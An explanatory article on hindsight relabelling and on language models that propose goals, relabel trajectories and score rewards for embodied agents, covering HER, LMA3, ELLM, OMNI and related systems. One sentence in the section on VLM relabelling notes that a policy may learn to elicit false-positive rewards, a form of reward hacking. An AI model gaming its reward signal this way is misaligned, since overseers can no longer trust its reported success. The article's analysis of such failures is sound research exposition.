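# Language models that generate goals and relabel rewards for embodied agents

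## Goals, rewards and hindsight relabelling

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, or a simulated one, such as a character in a virtual house. Researchers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a long time people chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rule and decided what counted as success. Since about 2023, several research groups have used language models and vision-language models (VLMs) for parts of this work. VLMs take images or video together with text and answer in text.

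Many of these systems build on an older idea, hindsight relabelling, in which the trainer keeps the record of a failed attempt and treats it as a success at whatever the agent did achieve.

### Policies, trajectories and goals

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the ordered record of observations and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives during the attempt. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return.

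A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input, so one network can pursue many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description given to the policy, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. An autotelic agent is one that represents, chooses and pursues its own goals.

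R(trajectory, g) denotes the reward for a trajectory given a goal g. When g is fixed as "put the cup in the bowl", R becomes an ordinary reward function that scores trajectories. Changing g gives a different reward function without changing R itself. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version for robots, in which R is 1 when the trajectory completes the instruction and 0 otherwise. When rewards arrive step by step, R(trajectory, g) is their total.

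### Why sparse rewards stall learning

A sparse reward, given only on completion, is easy to write but hard to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a toy problem in which the world is a row of n bits and each action flips one bit. Every attempt starts with a random row and a random target row and lasts n steps. The agent loses 1 point for each step on which its row doesn't match the target.

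With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible targets. Ten flips can reach at most ten new rows, so an untrained agent finds the target in about one attempt in a hundred at best. The other attempts all score −10, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. At 40 bits there are more than a trillion rows, and in practice the agent will never receive a reward other than −1. Better exploration doesn't help, because even a very varied set of attempts reaches almost none of the rows.

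Physical space has the same problem. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that in a noisy continuous world of n dimensions, the chance of landing within ε of a chosen goal shrinks like ε^n. In their test, a standard goal-conditioned learner stopped learning when the number of dimensions reached six, where halving ε cuts the chance by a factor of 64. Newer training methods also have this problem. Some robot training now compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same instruction. Xu and colleagues note that if the whole group fails, every reward equals the average and the policy doesn't change.

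The traditional remedy is a shaped reward, which rewards partial progress, for instance by penalizing the agent for its distance from the target. This works for the row of bits, but for a robot it often requires much expertise and can go wrong in ways described below.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which leaves the reward sparse and changes the goal after the agent has acted. Suppose the row starts at 0000000000 and the target g is 1011001110. The agent makes ten flips, some on the same bit, and ends at 0110100001. HER then processes this attempt in five steps.

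1. Attempt. The policy takes in the row and the target g, and acts for ten steps.
2. Store. The program saves every transition (row, action, reward, next row) in a memory called the replay buffer, along with g. All ten rewards are −1.
3. Substitute. It takes the row that the agent actually reached, 0110100001, as a new goal g′.
4. Recompute. It works out what the same ten steps earn under g′. If the agent arrived at that row only with its last flip, the answer is nine rewards of −1 and then a 0. It saves this second copy as well.
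5. Train off-policy. The learning algorithm draws on both copies.

The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks and has no effect on how the world responds. Flipping the third bit flips the third bit, whatever the target. But a policy pursuing g′ from the start would probably have chosen other flips, so the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning able to learn from actions that the current policy would not have taken. Q-learning is the standard example. It trains an estimate Q(s, a, g) of the return from taking action a in state s under goal g, and for the relabelled copy it moves Q(s, a, g′) towards

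R(s′, g′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g′),

where s′ is the next state and R(s′, g′) the reward for that single step. The goal that the agent was pursuing at the time appears nowhere in the formula.

One relabelled attempt shows only how to reach one row of bits. Over thousands of attempts, the substituted goals spread across the 1,024 possible rows, and a network that takes the goal as input can learn the rule they share, which is to flip a bit where the row and target differ. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' test, a deep Q-network (DQN) solved the problem up to 13 bits without hindsight and up to 50 with it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) repeats the comparison independently and reports that plain DQN learned nothing even at 8 bits, while DQN with hindsight experience replay did learn. The point at which plain DQN fails evidently depends on the set-up, but hindsight helped by a wide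 margin in both comparisons.

The results with a simulated robot arm persuaded more people. The seven-jointed arm had to push a box to a target position, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. DDPG, an established algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped a little, but only with sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, though for pick-and-place half the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper.

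Using only the final state as a substitute goal was enough for pushing and pick-and-place, but sliding needed goals from random later moments of the same attempt. Four or eight substitutes per original goal worked best. Performance fell beyond eight because the original goals became too rare in the buffer.

Surprisingly, the arm failed all three tasks with every shaped reward that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because clumsy contact reduced its reward. A year later, much the same team got HER to learn from distance-based rewards in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), but sparse rewards still worked better.

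The pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a physical robot without further training, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise in the observed positions. Five trials is a small sample, but hindsight relabelling has remained in use. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call it "ubiquitous" where the reward is a simple yes or no at the end.

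### Three operations that are easy to confuse

The literature uses "relabelling" loosely, which causes problems when language models are involved. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the cup in the bowl, and the robot puts a spoon in the bowl instead. The reward under the instruction g is R(trajectory, g) = 0.

| Operation | What changes | What happens to the spoon attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal relabelling | The goal attached to the trajectory | Its instruction becomes "put the spoon in the bowl" |
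| Reward relabelling | The score attached to the trajectory | The trainer computes its reward again, under the old instruction or a new one |
| Reward rewriting | The function R itself | Perhaps nothing; later attempts face a different rule |

HER relabels the goal and then the reward, replacing g with g′ and computing R(trajectory, g′) = 1. Rewards can also be relabelled without changing the goal. Suppose a learned reward model misclassified the spoon as a cup and scored the attempt 1. When the trainers correct the model and rerun it on the stored attempt, the score drops to 0 but the instruction stays the same. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns its reward function from a trainer's feedback, relabels all of the agent's past experience every time it updates the reward model. Otherwise, the buffer would mix scores from different versions of the model.

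Unlike goal relabelling, which gets more out of data the robot already has, reward rewriting changes what the robot will learn to do next. An engineer or a language model might edit the code of R so that gripping the cup earns 0.2 even if the cup never reaches the bowl. The spoon attempt still earns nothing, because the robot never touched the cup. But a future attempt that lifts the cup and drops it would now earn 0.2, so the policy will drift towards lifting cups.

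### Why goals in words are harder

HER needs a reward function that the program can evaluate for any goal, and a way to identify a goal that a given state satisfies. Both are trivial for the robot arm because the goal is a position for the box, so the achieved goal is the box's position in that state.

Relabelling with numerical goals still requires choosing which numbers count. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) point out in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* that a state satisfies every goal set that contains it. For example, a cube in the right place satisfies "cube here" whatever the gripper is doing. If relabelling demands the whole state, including joint angles and velocities, the policy trains on goals far stricter than intended. On simulated manipulation tasks, average success was 24.5% with whole-state goals and 55.0% when a goal could specify only the variables that mattered.

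*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why language widens the gap. First, many instructions fit the same state. For example, a robot holding a banana has satisfied both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". Second, no formula turns a state into an instruction. The robot records camera pixels and joint angles, and a person or a model must infer from these that it put a spoon in a bowl.

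If the possible goals form a fixed list and a program can check each one, an agent can learn about all of them at once. Matthews and colleagues defined 512 goals in a survival game, such as holding a certain number of logs or standing beside a furnace, and designed a network that learns about all 512 from every step. However, goals written as sentences do not form a fixed list, and no program exists to check most of them.

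Researchers applied hindsight relabelling to language instructions before large language models were available. In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a "teacher" describes in words what the agent did. If the instruction was to go to the armor and the agent walked to a blue torch, the stored attempt becomes a success at "Go to blue torch". The teacher was a program with access to the game's internal state, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the teacher with a network that learned to write instructions from the agent's own successes. In a small grid world, plain DQN hardly beat chance at fetching the right object, while the agent with learned labels did nearly as well as one with perfect labels. However, the network needed 1,000 successful attempts before it could start labelling, so it can't help an agent that never succeeds.

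*HIGhER* also reports an encouraging result about bad labels. Each instruction named four attributes of an object, and the experimenters corrupted each attribute with a 50% chance, leaving only about one label in sixteen intact. The agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. This result may not carry over to robots, because in this grid world fewer than two attributes, on average, were enough to pick out the right object, so a half-wrong label often still identified it.

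### When the outcome was partly luck

Hindsight treats whatever happened as something the agent brought about. If chance played a part, that is a mistake, and it doesn't average out.

Plappert and colleagues described the problem in 2018, though they had not encountered it in practice, and Blier and Ollivier later proved it. Their construction can be added to the row of bits by giving the agent one more action, which jumps to a random row and freezes it there. The jump reaches a requested target only once in 1,024 tries, but when each jump is relabelled with the row where it landed, every relabelled copy shows a one-step success. With four substituted goals for each original, and an agent that tries the jump equally often whatever the target, about 80% of the stored jumps towards any given target are successes, compared with a true success rate of 0.1%. Blier and Ollivier found that HER learns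 to choose the jump every time. They also proved that HER has no such bias where each action has one fixed result and every target is reachable.

Hindsight experience replay (HER) can mislead a robot when chance affects the outcome, as when the robot slips or an object rolls. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias because a goal enters the relabelled data only when nothing prevented the robot from reaching it. A simulated car trained with HER learned to run red lights. A simulated robot throwing a ball, with wind on half the attempts, hit its target 55% of the time with HER and 75% after reweighting the data to cancel the bias. In a navigation task where an obstacle sometimes blocked the short route, the HER policy kept driving into the obstacle. On the blocked course in simulation, the HER policy succeeded about half the time and the corrected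 policy nearly always. On a physical robot, the HER policy reached 4 goals out of 10 and the corrected policy reached 6. The correction requires about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update.

Some systems imitate the relabelled attempts instead of using rewards, and they have the same problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses policies that learn by copying attempts with a desired outcome. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the recorded attempts that received 1 were gambles. A policy that copies those attempts gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would give it 1 every time. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the losing gambles are still excluded from the attempts that the policy copies.

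A relabeller that labels videos one at a time can make the same error. If the robot knocks the spoon and it happens to bounce into the bowl, "put the spoon in the bowl" correctly describes the video, but the video is a poor example of how to do the task.

### What language models add, and the parts to look for

Pretraining gives a model general knowledge of how words relate to scenes and actions, which earlier relabellers had to learn from scratch or get from a game's internals. A VLM can describe what a robot did in a failed attempt, even if the robot has never succeeded. A language model can also propose goals that no engineer listed. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a language model to set goals and to relabel and judge attempts, so in principle the agent can pursue any goal that can be expressed in words.

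In the original HER, a substituted goal is guaranteed to be correct because the program reads it from the state. Relabelling with a VLM loses this guarantee. The VLM can describe something that didn't happen, and the same model or a second one can then confirm the description. This produces a false positive, a failed attempt that training reinforces as a success. A policy may even learn to produce such errors, which is one form of reward hacking.

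The same parts recur across the cases, and it helps to identify who or what fills each one in a given system. The goal generator proposes what the agent should attempt next, and may be a language model, a person or a fixed list. The relabeller reads or watches a trajectory and identifies the goals it achieved, though some systems have no relabeller. The reward model scores how well a trajectory met a goal. It may be a simulator's exact check or a VLM's rating of a video, and a reported success rate means something different in each case.

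The last part is the policy update, which uses the labelled trajectories to change the agent's behaviour. Some systems recompute rewards and train by reinforcement learning, sometimes correcting for data that the robot gathered under a different instruction. Others imitate the relabelled attempts directly. Imitation is simpler, but *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that the policy then learns only that these movements put a spoon in the bowl, not that they were wrong for the cup.

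## LMA3: an agent that invents, relabels and scores its own goals

LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent) is an early system in which one language model acts as goal generator, relabeller and reward model. Researchers from MIT, Microsoft Research and Inria, a French computer science institute, introduced it in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. The agent works in a text-only simulated kitchen and receives no list of tasks.

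### Autotelic agents and IMAGINE

Autotelic agents, named from the Greek words for self and goal, set their own goals. They are appealing because they could keep acquiring skills long after a fixed list of tasks had run out. However, they must also be able to tell when they have reached a goal, and designers have usually supplied at least part of that ability. Colas and colleagues sort autotelic agents by how much they learn for themselves. The least autonomous get both their goal representations and their reward functions from designers. Others learn to represent goals but use a hand-written reward function, and the most autonomous learn both.

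IMAGINE, the direct predecessor of LMA3, learns from a partner, a hard-coded program that describes what it does. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, put a simulated hand in a flat world with three objects at a time, such as a dog, a cactus and a sofa. The hand can grasp things, make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and make plants grow by bringing them water. After each attempt, the partner lists what the hand achieved in short sentences like "grasp red cat". IMAGINE uses these sentences to train a network that checks whether a scene satisfies a description, and this network supplies the rewards.

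IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. If the partner has used both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the program treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. Once it has also received "grasp green tree", it can set itself the goal "grow green tree". The same rule produces impossible goals such as "grow red lamp", and only 45% of the invented goals were achievable. Agents that invented goals still succeeded at 76% of the test goals, which the partner had never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't invent goals.

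Plants are the best example. The partner described how animals grew but never mentioned that plants could grow. When the experimenters first tested the agents on growing a plant, the agents brought it food as often as water, just as they would for an animal. The reward network had generalized better than the policy and rewarded only water. Once the agents began practising this goal on their own, they gradually switched to water.

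*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that IMAGINE learns only simplified sentences that follow fixed patterns. Swapping words can't produce goals outside those patterns, and the rule doesn't filter out combinations that make no sense, so in a kitchen it would generate goals like opening the parsley. IMAGINE also needs the partner to get started. LMA3 replaces both the partner and the word swapping with a pretrained language model, which its designers treat as a crude model of human interests and common sense.

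### One episode in the kitchen

The kitchen, called CookingWorld, contains seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. The game has 143 actions, and at each step the agent can choose from the 30 to 50 that are currently possible. For instance, it can't slice a potato until it has picked up the knife. After every action, the game describes the result in a sentence or two.

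An episode late in training starts with a call to the language model as goal generator. The model receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, and it must propose a new, more ambitious goal with two to four steps from that list. In one case, it proposed rearranging the yellow apple and the yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard. It divided this into four subgoals: pick up the apple, take the potato, put the potato in the cupboard and put the apple in the cupboard.

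For each subgoal, the agent then looks up a stored sequence of actions that achieved it before, and it runs these sequences one after another. It cuts the last sequence short at a random point 20% of the time. It spends any remaining steps on random actions, favouring those it has tried least often. These random actions let it discover outcomes that no one proposed, and running the subgoal sequences first lets it explore from unusual situations, such as having both hands full of produce.

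In the second call, the model acts as relabeller. It receives the full record of the episode and lists up to 10 goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which the agent completed each one. The model does not use the original goal. If the apple ended up in the fridge, the model could write "refrigerate the yellow apple", one of the goals LMA3 discovered.

A third call uses the model as a reward model. The prompt contains the same record and the goals to check, which are the overall goal, the subgoals and everything the relabeller listed. For each goal, the model outputs yes or no and, if yes, the step at which the goal was completed. Checking the relabeller's list is meant to catch false descriptions, but the same model produced that list.

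For each goal the relabeller named, the program stores the actions from the start of the episode to the step where the goal was completed, under the goal's description. If the memory already holds a sequence for that goal, the program keeps the shorter of the two. Later episodes can use the new entry as a subgoal, so simple skills become parts of longer ones.

The generator can't work this way at the start because the agent has no mastered goals to combine. In the first episode, the agent acts at random. For the next 4,000 episodes, it picks goals at random from those that the relabeller has named and the reward model has confirmed. The generator takes over after this bootstrapping phase.

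### A memory in place of a policy

LMA3's goal-conditioned policy is a lookup table from descriptions to action sequences, and no network, including the language model, learns during these episodes. LMA3 uses a table to save money, because a neural policy would need far more episodes and each episode requires several calls to the language model.

The table works because every episode starts in the same kitchen and every action has the same result, so a sequence that sliced the potato once will slice it again. That predictability also rules out the lucky outcomes that mislead hindsight relabelling in less predictable worlds. But if someone moved the knife to another drawer, every sequence that uses the knife could fail. The table also doesn't generalize between ingredients, so a sequence for frying the red apple doesn't help with the yellow one.

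Chaining is fragile even in the fixed kitchen. Each stored sequence begins from the kitchen's starting state, but the second sequence in a chain runs in a kitchen that the first has already changed. For example, if both begin by opening the fridge, it is already open when the second starts. The relabeller partly makes up for this because it can still describe whatever the agent does instead.

### What LMA3 learned

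In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Some were as plain as "pick up the knife". Others used words and categories that don't appear in the game, such as "waste food" and "cook two red ingredients".

However, 9,000 descriptions are not 9,000 skills, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. To get a better measure, the researchers grouped goals by the stem of their first word, usually a verb, and borrowed a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

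D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where p_s is the share of goals that begin with stem s. With q = 0, this simply counts the stems. As q approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which gives little weight to rare stems. If 99% of an agent's goals began with "cut" and 1% with "cook", the first measure would be 2 and the second only about 1.06. LMA3 was more diverse than its stripped-down versions on both measures. But stems are also imperfect, because "grab" and "pick" still count separately.

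The researchers also wrote 69 goals of their own, such as "slice the red apple" and "open the fridge", to test whether LMA3 learned to do things people would want done in a kitchen. They hid this list from the agent and scored the agent with exact, hand-coded checks. Most versions of LMA3 reached a large fraction of these goals during training.

Many of the remaining failures came from labelling. After training, the researchers ran an oracle relabeller, a program that reliably detects all 69 goals, over the agent's stored action sequences. The agent's score rose to nearly 100% without any further actions in the kitchen. For example, the agent might have already sliced the red apple, but the language model had described something else.

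The table gives the scores after this step, averaged over five runs. "Human tips" are more imaginative example goals in the relabeller's prompt. "Chain-of-thought" means the prompts include written reasoning before each answer. The baseline trained on the 69 goals directly, with the oracle relabeller available throughout.

| Version | Success on the 69 goals |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Without human tips | 99% |
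| Without human tips or goal generator | 98% |
| Without human tips or chain-of-thought | 96% |
| Baseline trained on the 69 goals | 100% |

These scores hardly distinguish the versions, and they are weak evidence that the language model's goals mattered. Most of the 69 goals take only a few actions, and the oracle gives credit for anything in the stored sequences, whatever the agent was trying to do. The comparison doesn't include an agent that always acts at random, so it's hard to tell how many goals 10,000 episodes of random actions would have reached. The hardest goal, following a recipe, is a better test. The agent must fetch cilantro and parsley from the fridge, find the knife, slice the parsley, and prepare and eat the meal. Two of the five full LMA3 runs managed it, as did three of the five runs without human tips.

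The ablations had clearer effects on diversity. Removing chain-of-thought greatly reduced it. Adding the goal generator increased it only slightly, while adding the human tips increased it lastingly. The tips also led to more goals that combined several actions, and slightly more that named categories, such as "fruit" or "container", instead of particular objects.

### Errors and costs

To test the reward model, the researchers labelled 100 trajectories by hand and compared its answers with their own. It missed 9% of the 56 real successes (about five) and accepted 9% of the 44 real failures (about four). With so few errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. False positives also do more damage when the agent rarely succeeds, because they then make up a larger share of the accepted attempts.

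The reward model's errors also affect the reported results, because the researchers had no hand-coded checks for the goals LMA3 invented and used the reward model to measure how well the agent had mastered them.

LMA3's memory is also sensitive to timing errors, because each stored sequence ends at the step where the goal is labelled complete. One of the worked examples in the relabeller's prompt contains such an error. A player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. The example's reasoning correctly places the cut at step 85, but its answer gives step 84. A sequence ending at step 84 would leave the potato whole. Because the program prefers shorter sequences, a label that comes too early can replace a sequence that works with one that doesn't.

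LMA3 used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023 that is far behind current ones. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with such simple text, so the 9% figures apply to LMA3 as built and are weak evidence of the method's limits.

The experiments took about 550,000 calls to the model, each using around 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At the time, a thousand tokens cost $0.002, so the total was about $4,400. One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. The researchers estimated that a neural policy able to generalize in a complex world would need about a million episodes, which would have raised the cost of a run to more than $20,000. They suggested training smaller models to take over the labelling and scoring.

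### How much people supplied

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* claims that LMA3 "does not require any human or engineer input". This is fair of the goals themselves, though people supplied a good deal in other ways. Nobody listed the 9,000 goals or wrote code to check them, whereas IMAGINE could not have started without its partner's descriptions.

The prompts are the clearest case. Each includes two worked examples that the researchers wrote. The relabeller's and reward model's examples are set in a house much like the test kitchen, where the player roasts an onion, opens a trash can and slices a potato. In the versions without human tips, the relabeller's sample answers include "open the trash can" and "cut a yellow potato", which both appear in almost the same words on the list of 69 goals. The researchers also instruct the relabeller to give the most "interesting,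 impressive, novel or creative" achievements, which is a loosely stated human preference.

The tips experiment measures how much such examples matter. Making the sample goals more abstract, while keeping their number roughly the same, changed the character of thousands of goals that the agent later collected. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes more generally that an agent's own goals are always constrained by its implementation or system prompt, even when the prompt is as vague as an instruction to have a creative impact.

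The kitchen's design also helped LMA3. The kitchen reset to the same state before each episode, the agent chose from a short list of possible actions at each step, and the game described the results in words. The relabeller could therefore read that the agent had sliced a potato, without having to interpret video. The generator relied on the reset too, because it could learn from the record of the previous episode what the next kitchen would contain.

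Even with this help, the generator's more ambitious goals were repetitive. Nearly all involved preparing a meal, with different ingredients or a different theme, such as "vegetarian" or "colorful". The researchers blamed the environment, since a kitchen with seven ingredients limits what an agent can do. That is probably part of the explanation, but in the same kitchen the relabeller found goals that weren't about preparing meals, such as "waste food" and "wield the knife".

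Language models may also be narrower than people when they choose goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and try to discover the recipe. The study compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people gradually explored the potions and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking the models to reason first, or to answer as a university student, helped only a little.

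This experiment doesn't show that LMA3's goals were unlike those that people would have chosen, because choosing among six potions is very different from inventing goals in words. But it weakens the assumption that a language model can stand in for human interests, and it used much newer models than gpt-3.5-turbo.

### Later agents that train a policy

The obvious next step was to replace the lookup table with a learned policy. Some of the same researchers had already tried a learned policy with a much simpler relabeller. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose actions in ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics in which the agent can boil or freeze water. A goal was a phrase such as "a substance called sodium chloride", and the agent reached it when the phrase appeared in the game's description of the room, so no language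 model was needed.

Their results matter for anyone who wants to use a trained policy with an LMA3-style relabeller. When the relabeller named every goal the agent had reached, trivial goals filled the replay buffer and kept the agent from making harder discoveries. The agent did better when the relabeller named only relevant goals and training drew more often on the rare attempts that reached difficult ones. This problem arises in a neural network because all the goals share the same training time. A lookup table avoids it because an entry for opening the fridge doesn't compete with an entry for making soup.

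Since then, the Inria group has mostly worked on learning. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language model by reinforcement learning and chooses which goals it should practise by estimating where it is improving fastest, but the goals come from a given set. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses the fragile chains of skills. It uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new map each time, so a fixed sequence of actions would soon fail.

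HERAKLES trains two policies together. A language model, Mistral 7B, reads a description of the scene and chooses the next subgoal. A much smaller network, with about 2 million parameters, takes the game's images as input and carries out the subgoal with basic actions. At first, the subgoals available to the language model are little more than single actions. When the pair reaches a goal through a chain of subgoals, the small network trains on the whole chain as one attempt at that goal. Another trained component estimates which goals the small network can now reach reliably, and the language model can then choose these as single steps. LMA3 made longer skills by joining recordings together, while HERAKLES trains a network that can adapt such skills to the current scene.

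After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES collected one piece of wood in 92% of tests and four pieces in 91%, although it had never trained on the longer task. The best of the three comparison methods fell from 88% for one piece to 55% for four. However, HERAKLES made a wooden pickaxe in only 47% of tests, compared with 75% for a language model trained to choose basic actions directly. When asked to make a wooden sword, which neither had practised, HERAKLES succeeded 40% of the time and the other model almost never did.

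This progress came without LMA3's most distinctive feature, inventing its own goals. HERAKLES trains on 17 goals that come with the game, along with their rewards, and Carta and colleagues list its reliance on goals supplied from outside as a limitation. In *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning agents*, a thesis defence that covers several of the group's systems, Romac (2026) also acknowledges that the work assumed existing goals and reward functions, and says "the next step is to generate goals".

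*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* tries to combine the two. A language model writes each goal as the code of a reward function, taking into account how difficult and learnable the goal should be, and a goal-conditioned policy trains on these goals. In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adapted version of an earlier task generator. Unlike a language model that reads a transcript, code always gives the same behaviour the same score, but it can only express goals that a program can check.

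Language models have improved so much that some agents now do without trained policies. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of a coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The instructions set no task but described the agent as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, set up bowling pins and tested how high they could throw blocks. As in LMA3, the world returned to the same starting state at regular intervals and the model's weights never changed. But these agents kept their skills as notes and short programs that they could reread and revise, whereas LMA3 had only fixed sequences of actions.

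Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a set time. Agents with 30 hours of experience generally did better than new ones. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique lowered its performance on the task that needed it. False notes could also do harm, much like a false positive in LMA3's memory. One agent had recorded as a fact that it couldn't put down the island's rock, and discovered its mistake only when it happened to try again at a different height. In the tests, deleting a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance.

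## ELLM, OMNI and MAGELLAN: choosing which goals to practise

An agent that gets its goals from a language model soon has more goals than it can practise. LMA3's generator didn't account for where the agent was improving. This omission matters more for a neural policy that has to divide its training time among many goals.

ELLM relies on a language model's common sense to choose goals, while MAGELLAN relies on estimates of the agent's improvement. OMNI uses both.

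### ELLM: rewarding sensible suggestions

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), a method for agents that have no task yet. Researchers usually reward such agents for reaching unfamiliar states, but an agent rewarded this way might work through every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house.

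At each step, ELLM's captioning program describes the scene and the agent's possessions in words. A language model reads the description and suggests several goals, such as "chop tree" or "attack cow". The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what it did. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns this caption and each suggestion g₁, …, gₖ into vectors, written E below. The reward depends on the best match:

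r = m if m > T, and 0 otherwise, where m = max over i of cos(E(caption), E(gᵢ)).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and T is a threshold that the designers set. If the agent chops a tree and "chop tree" is among the suggestions, it gets a reward of about 1.

A novelty filter then removes "chop tree" from the suggestions for the rest of the episode. Without this filter, the agent learned only to repeat a few easy goals.

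Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, the survival game that HERAKLES later used. They replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with pairs of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as drinking a tree. ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. An agent with exact rewards for all valid goals unlocked 9, and agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. When the trained agents guided the exploration of new agents on seven further tasks, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven.

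About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but a third of the rewards went to actions that made no sense, such as mining grass. The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. Some of the common sense came from the people who wrote the prompt, because its two worked examples contained 6 of the 10 sensible actions that earned the agent rewards. A prompt with a single, shorter example worked about as well in a preliminary test, although only 34% of its suggestions were good.

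In Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies a room with five misplaced objects, and the language model answers yes or no to whether each object belongs in each place. ELLM beat the novelty-based methods in three of the four rooms. Its success was much higher in the two rooms where the model recognized more than 85% of the correct places than in the other two, where it recognized 50% and 67%.

Most of these experiments used captions taken directly from the simulator. A captioner trained on human descriptions produced many false positives, especially when goals shared a word. For example, chopping a tree often earned a reward for chopping grass. Performance dropped with this captioner but remained fairly good.

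ELLM doesn't track success rates, so it can keep rewarding a goal that the agent mastered long ago, as long as the agent hasn't yet achieved it in the current episode.

### OMNI: learning progress with a filter

Learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. It is zero for goals the agent always fails and for goals it always achieves, so choosing goals by learning progress favours goals the agent sometimes achieves. Most methods take the absolute value, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

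However, learning progress can't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation of an old one. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Each new arrangement starts with a low success rate that rises with practice, so the agent keeps making progress without learning anything very different.

They recreated this problem in Crafter by adding 90 repetitive tasks, such as "collect 7 wood", to 15 tasks that they considered interesting. They also added 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. If the agent improved equally at all 105 learnable tasks, a method based on learning progress would spend six-sevenths of its practice on the repetitive ones.

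OMNI handles this by using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. It first labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting, then asks the model which of the others are boring compared with it. It repeats both steps on the remaining tasks until every task is labelled interesting or boring. It then multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned over ten runs. BabyAI is a grid world with instructions of up to five steps, and AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D kitchen. A task counted as learned once the success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

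| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 learnable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI even learned more of the repetitive tasks than the method that practised them more often. The AI2-THOR result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues tested each method on the tasks it had sampled. GPT-4 proposed OMNI's tasks, which included simple ones like finding the coffee machine. The other methods drew random tasks with up to ten stages, so OMNI may have done better partly because its tasks were easier.

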